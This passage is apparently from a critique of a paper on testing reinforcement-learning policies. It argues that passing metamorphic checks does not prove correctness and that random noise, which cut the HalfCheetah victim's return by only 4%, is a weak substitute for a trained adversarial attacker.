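Gross and colleagues note that passing the metamorphic checks is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be correct. The same is true of adversarial tests, whose value depends on the attack the tester supplies. The paper treats random noise as a special type of adversarial attack, but noise is a very weak substitute for a trained attacker, and it lowered the return of the HalfCheetah victim in the table by only 4%.
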